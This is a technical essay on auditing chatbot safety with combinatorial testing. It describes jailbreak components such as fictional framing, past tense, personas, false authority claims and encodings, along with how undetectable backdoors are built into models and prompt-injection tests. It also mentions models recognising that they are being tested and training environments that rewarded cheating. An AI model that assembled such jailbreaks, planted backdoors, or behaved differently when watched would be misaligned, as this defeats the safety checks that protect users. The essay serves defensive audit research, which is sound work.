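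### Coverage as a measure of remaining risk

Combinatorial coverage is another way to measure what remains untested. In *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk After Testing*, Simos, Kleine and colleagues measured it for lists of the encryption settings that secure web connections. The main international list contains 317 of about 8,400 possible configurations. It covers 45% of the possible settings for pairs of options and 16% for groups of three. A list recommended by an EU agency covers 86% for pairs. A configuration added to the international list is therefore more likely than one added to the EU agency's list to introduce a pair that nobody has used before, and any fault in that pair would also be new.

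Covering small combinations also covers some larger ones. If each condition has *v* values and a test set covers every combination of values for every group of *t* conditions, it also covers at least 1/*v* of the combinations for each group of *t* + 1. For example, the four-test array described earlier covers every pair of settings for three on-off conditions, and half of the eight settings for all three.

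These percentages are shares of faults, not probabilities of failure. Suppose an auditor tests every pair of conditions, and 90% of faults need at most two conditions, as the interaction rule suggests for ordinary software. The tests would then trigger about 90% of the faults, if no other condition masked them. The auditor still would not know how many faults remained or how often users would encounter them.

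Auditors can use usage logs to put an upper bound on how often untested combinations cause failures. If the logs show that at most one conversation in 100,000 contains an untested combination, then untested combinations can cause failures in at most one conversation in 100,000. This bound requires a complete list of the relevant conditions and a reliable way to recognise them in the logs. Auditors also need to estimate the failure rate for tested combinations separately, since a model may pass a test by chance.

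### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can make some backdoors practically impossible to detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

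One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model checks whether certain details of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and changes its decision if they do. For an auditor who can only send inputs, finding any input on which this model differs from one without the mechanism would be as hard as forging a signature. Seeing existing triggers doesn't help in making a new one. The interaction strength is very high, and a partly correct signature has no effect, so testing smaller combinations doesn't help an auditor find the full one.

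An auditor with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The developer runs the normal training algorithm on the correct data but tampers with the random numbers it uses. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. The proof applies to a simple learning method called random Fourier features, and a similar proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer, but neither applies to large language models.

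*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes how Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into a transformer's weights in 2024, so that even an auditor with full access can't feasibly trigger the backdoor. In 2025, Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender can efficiently recognise triggers if the backdoored function comes from a class that can be learned efficiently. They also showed that, under a cryptographic assumption, this defence is impossible for some broader classes. Goldwasser and others have since developed a way to remove certain backdoors without detecting them first.

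Kaneko proves a limit on backdoors that an attacker plants only by choosing the labels of training examples. If a training process can teach a model the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can use the same process to learn the rule. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attacked models learned the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, neither did better than chance.

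Another experiment varied the interaction strength by using triggers that required between one and ten particular strings to be present. Defenders with correctly labelled examples needed about as many examples as the attacker had used. When they had to find likely triggers by analysing the attacked model, they needed more examples for combinations of three or more strings, and most runs failed with ten strings. The defenders also knew which response the backdoor produced, which an auditor looking for an unknown failure wouldn't know.

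The worst-case cryptographic proofs are poor evidence that accidental failures are impossible to find, because accidental failures aren't hidden on purpose. Ordinary training involves no secret key, and many known jailbreaks have parts that each weaken the model on their own, so a search can build on partial successes. Kaneko's result is some indirect support for this, since training on labelled examples could not install a rule that was too hard to learn.

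A failure can also be missed without being hidden on purpose. The four-condition failure is so rare that more than half of all samples of 100,000 conversations would not include it. Kaneko's models also partly memorised the training triggers for the rule they couldn't learn, distinguishing those triggers from other training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy. A model could therefore respond badly to many specific inputs that follow no pattern it has learned, and an auditor without the training data would have little to guide a search for them.

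If an auditor can't trust the developer, even a perfect test record doesn't rule out a deliberate, signature-based backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest instead having the developer prove that it ran the agreed training process, using random numbers it could not manipulate. Producing this proof would take considerably more computation than training alone, and the approach works only if both sides can specify the training process in advance.

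## What would a full audit involve, and what do current audits cover?

An audit of every combination of three conditions out of ten takes about 38,000 responses, fewer than some testers already collect from a single model. Testers in 2026 combine conditions, often many at once, but they rarely publish a list of the combinations they covered or test the parts of each combination separately.

### A plan for ten conditions

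Suppose an outside auditor with ordinary paid access wants to know whether a chatbot answers harmful requests when several everyday changes happen at once. The auditor lists ten conditions, each with two possible values.

| Condition | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | Hausa |
| Tense | present | past |
| Framing | plain request | fictional story |
| Batching | request alone | among eight harmless questions |
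| Opening | model's choice | prompt dictates the first words |
| Format | ordinary text | JSON |
| Conversation | first message | after five harmless turns |
| System prompt | developer's default | discourages refusals |
| Reasoning effort | low | high |
| Tools | none | web search |

Past-tense wording, fictional framing and batching have all weakened models' safety behaviour in earlier tests. Any business that builds on the model could choose the last three settings. The auditor tests ciphers and scrambled spelling separately because they would make many combined prompts unreadable.

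Covering every pair of conditions takes six tests, and NIST's standard array covers every group of three with 13 tests. Seven more tests is a modest increase, so the auditor chooses an interaction strength of three. The 13 tests also include at least half of the 16 possible settings of any four conditions, so they may catch some four-way failures too.

The audit next needs 50 requests, ten for each of five kinds of harm. Each must still be harmful after it is rewritten. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote half of their test requests in *AI Security Leaderboard* so that the information itself is dangerous, whatever the user's stated purpose. They rejected requests such as how to get a gun to shoot a crowd, which becomes an ordinary question about getting a gun once the purpose is removed. Translating a request or turning it into a story can also remove its stated purpose, so people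 should check all 650 prompts (13 tests of 50 requests) before the audit starts.

With 59 repeats, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on 5% of attempts. The array then takes 13 × 50 × 59 = 38,350 responses. Testing all 1,024 combinations as thoroughly would take 3,020,800.

Judge errors change these figures. Timm and colleagues' automated judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers. At those error rates, 59 repeats would give only a 90% chance of catching the 5% failure, and the auditor would need 77 for a 95% chance. The judge would also flag about 880 answers from a model that never failed, and reading them at two minutes each would take people almost 30 hours.

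### Spending the same budget differently

Each of the 13 tests uses 2,950 responses, which the auditor could spread over more requests by making fewer attempts at each. Suppose a dangerous combination appears in only one test and affects 2% of requests, and each affected request fails on 5% of attempts. The table gives the chance that that test produces at least one failure, ignoring judge errors.

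| Requests | Repeats of each | Chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59 | 62% |
| 295 | 10 | 91% |
| 2,950 | 1 | 95% |

Testing more requests helps because a sample of 50 often contains none of the 2% that are vulnerable. But somebody has to write and check each request, and a single flagged answer may be a judge's mistake. A sensible compromise is to try 295 requests ten times each, then run further repeats only on those that produced a flagged answer and a random selection of the others.

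The auditor could also vary the combinations instead of repeating the same 13. Sending 37 requests once under each of the 1,024 combinations would take 37,888 responses, slightly fewer than the original budget. Any three conditions are all on in 128 of these combinations, so each request gets 128 attempts with that trio present. If a fourth condition masks the failure, 64 of those attempts could still reveal it. In the array, that trio might appear in only one test, and a masking condition in that test would hide the failure.

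When a script can change the settings, spreading the attempts in this way is therefore better than repeating a small array, although it leaves fewer requests and makes failures harder to reproduce. The array is more useful when each new combination takes substantial work to prepare, such as when the auditor has to alter the model.

### Following up failures

Suppose a model answers one request on about 30% of attempts when six test conditions are on. Removing each condition in turn, with ten attempts each time, takes 60 responses. If the failure rate is 5% instead, the auditor needs 59 attempts for each removal, or 354 in all. Twenty failures at that rate would take about 7,000 responses, so the audit needs to reserve responses for this work.

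If two conditions remain, the auditor tests the baseline, each condition alone and the pair, using new attempts.

### Adding conditions inside the model

An auditor who has the weights can add internal conditions, such as 4-bit compression, a little harmless fine-tuning, or steering that suppresses the model's awareness of being tested. If these double the list to 20 on-off conditions, covering every group of three takes at most 18 tests, so the total rises only to 53,100 responses.

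If one internal change matters more than the others, such as compressing the model for download, the auditor can run the whole 13-test array with and without it. This takes 76,700 responses and tests every group of three input conditions on both versions of the model.

The auditor can also look for hidden backups by disabling the attention heads that contribute most to refusal. The audit report should present these results separately, because users of a hosted chatbot can't disable its attention heads.

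### Repeating the audit after an update

Auditors must rerun the whole array whenever a model's weights change. For example, all ten expert-built biology jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues had found stopped working between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model was about as vulnerable or more so. A model's sensitivity to being tested can also change between versions, as peralice found with Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

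Smaller changes need less work. If the developer replaces only the filter that screens answers, the auditor can run the saved answers through the new one, provided the old filter did not block or alter them. If only the default system prompt changes, the auditor repeats only the tests that used it, about half of the array.

A clean result can also go out of date as models become more capable. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that it missed flaws in some of its training environments because it had checked them against older, weaker models and did not recheck the older environments after improving its methods. A later audit found that about half of the computer-use environments rewarded cheating or made it possible.

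Auditors need to confirm that each setting really changed. Gray Swan, a security company that tests Anthropic's models, found that earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the default had changed and the testers had not set the option explicitly. An array with this error would appear to cover a condition that never varied.

### What the auditor could honestly publish

If the original plan produced no confirmed failures, the auditor could publish this sentence:

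> We tried each of 50 harmful requests 59 times on this version of the model, with its safeguards on, under 13 configurations. These configurations include every combination of settings for any three of the ten listed conditions. We confirmed no harmful answers. We had about a 90% chance of catching any request that failed 5% of the time in one of those configurations.

The 90% allows for the judge's misses. The audit used only one story, one foreign language and one alternative system prompt, so the sentence doesn't support the shorter claim that the model is safe against any three changes. If the 50 requests were a random sample from a larger set, the auditor could add that, in any given configuration, at most about 6% of that set would produce a confirmed failure in 59 attempts, with 95% confidence.

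### Checking the claims in system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its behaviour and safety tests. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) checked the Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cards for claims about mental health and self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and bias.

| Claims | Number |
|---|---|
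| Safety claims found | 56 |
| Testable by prompting | 29 |
| Matched by at least one prompt in a public test set | 17 |
| Of these, claims that a harmful answer could contradict | 9 |
| Contradicted by a confirmed answer | 6 |

Of the 27 claims that prompting can't test, 18 concerned unobservable behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. Six concerned one component in isolation, such as a filter.

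Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original requests. The researchers then made small edits, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding adjectives, paraphrasing, or substituting one social group for another, and sent 1,836 edited prompts to both models. Three judge models, deciding by majority vote, identified 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but answered the edited one.

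Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them. In 159 cases, the edit had removed the harmful intent, and in 94 others the model had not actually complied. A report based on the judges alone would have overstated the number of failures sixteenfold. The reviewers didn't check the answers that the judges marked as refusals, so the true number may be higher than 19.

The count of six contradicted claims depends partly on how broadly one reads the claims. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs in a particular bias test. Moshood and colleagues counter this with a list of slurs against Asian Americans, which the model gave five times out of five after refusing a similar request about Black people. This is a real failure, but it occurred outside the test Anthropic was describing.

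The edits could build on one another, and the researchers prioritised longer chains when choosing which prompts to run. However, they attributed each result to the last edit in its chain and did not compare the chain with its parts, so some of the 19 failures may come from interactions between edits. The researchers recorded every chain, so an auditor could check this by removing the edits one at a time.

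### The AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI test combined attacks directly. Each attack starts with one of 23 core strategies, such as asking the model to fill gaps in an invented technical manual. It may add any of 21 supporting techniques, including personas and false claims of authority, as well as one of 17 transformations, such as an encoding, and one of six follow-up messages. The researchers allow only one transformation because chains of them tend to become unreadable.

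These parts form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers sampled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They dropped weak attacks early to save money.

| Stage | Requests per area | Success needed to pass |
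|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | all 72 | 75% |

The next table gives the number of universal jailbreaks they found in July 2026.

| Model | From 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their tools could find a universal jailbreak by random search for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between these models and the other two is far too large to be due to chance.

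The zeros don't show that a model has no dangerous combinations. By the rule of three, 1,000 random attacks without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The scoring also wouldn't count an attack that worked on 40% of requests as a success. It is still suitable for ranking models.

The researchers also measured how much each technique raised the average success rate of the random attacks. They did not report whether pairs of techniques worked better than the stronger technique alone, so the results don't show how much of the attacks' strength came from interactions. The same data could help answer this, because the techniques varied independently in the random sample.

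The first stage alone took 60,000 responses per model, more than the 38,350 in the audit plan, so the number of responses required doesn't explain why coverage reports are rare.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, proposes that developers use state-of-the-art safeguards against the same kinds of attack. No known or easily discovered attack of these kinds should reliably obtain usable help with cyberattacks or with the weapons in the other four areas. Timm and colleagues state that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, partly because their tests exclude attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The standard calls for combined attacks but does not specify an interaction strength.

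### What developers' automated audits vary

Anthropic's automated audits change many conditions at once. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions based on roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions. It could write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, change the amount of reasoning, and insert text into Mythos 5.1's earlier answers. It could also restart a conversation, so one session might contain dozens of attempts. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

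This can find combinations that aren't on any fixed list, but Anthropic reports average scores rather than the combinations tried. The audit can therefore support claims about the cases it found and comparisons between models, but not claims about how much of the range of possible combinations it covered. According to figures that cheema cites, recognising the test appeared to have influenced a substantive choice in 35% of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts.

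Anthropic says that most of its audit sessions are in English, that very long tasks and groups of cooperating models get limited coverage, and that the audit doesn't look for subtle misalignment after a jailbreak. Each of these gaps leaves out combinations of conditions as well as single ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that some misalignment may depend on context in ways that are harder to find than the company expects.

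Other tests in the system card change one or two settings at a time. In one test, an attacker hides instructions in material that a coding agent reads. Anthropic compares results with and without probes that look for such instructions. For two models, it also compares results with and without thinking. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Thinking | Probes off | Probes on |
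|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | on | 2.68 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | off | 3.61 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | on | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | off | 0.15 | 0.20 |

This is a complete two-by-two design. The probes helped by a similar factor for Opus 5 whether thinking was on or off, but for Sonnet 5 they helped only with thinking on. With 8,000 attempts in each cell, the increase from 0.15% to 0.20% is only about four attacks, which could easily be chance.

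The card also gives an example of a safeguard changing the behaviour of the whole system. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead. Anthropic found this combination slightly less aligned than Fable 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

In tests of web browsing without the usual extra safeguards, an older model took over from Fable 5.1 in the 16% of attempts that triggered a filter, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of these attempts, compared with less than 1% when Fable 5.1 answered directly. The attempts that triggered the filter may have been harder to resist, and on another benchmark the two rates were almost equal. Still, an auditor who tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed most of these failures.

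### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires developers to run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, on models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which adds open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and, with some exceptions, evaluation by independent outsiders. Anthropic's compliance framework covers this code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The code doesn't specify how many perturbations to combine or which combinations to test.

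NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It recommends testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, and a companion document on generative AI recommends red-teaming. Neither document requires combinatorial coverage, although NIST has done much of the research on covering arrays.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, comes closer to the problem. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor performs poorly in a particular scene. Developers must look for triggering conditions, which are features of a situation that set off a dangerous reaction or stop the system from preventing one. Low sun and worn lane markings might do this only together. Developers must also show that the remaining risk, including risk from unknown situations, is acceptably low. The standard doesn't require them to test every combination up to a fixed size,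 and it doesn't apply to chatbots.

### What outside auditors can reach

Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Claude Opus 5 itself. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, had access to the model for ten business days and could see its reasoning. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of staff. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on access to the model and some information from the company. Both agreements were unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

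METR was assessing the models' ability to do AI research, not their refusals, but similar access would be enough for the basic audit plan. The plan's 38,350 responses would come to fewer than 4,000 a day over ten working days. An auditor could not test the internal conditions without the weights or the developer's help.

Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking filters on. This makes their tests more like ordinary use and reduces the risk from leaked access. But when a filter blocks a request or passes it to an older model, the tester can't see what the new model would have done, so they can't measure joint failures without the developer's help.
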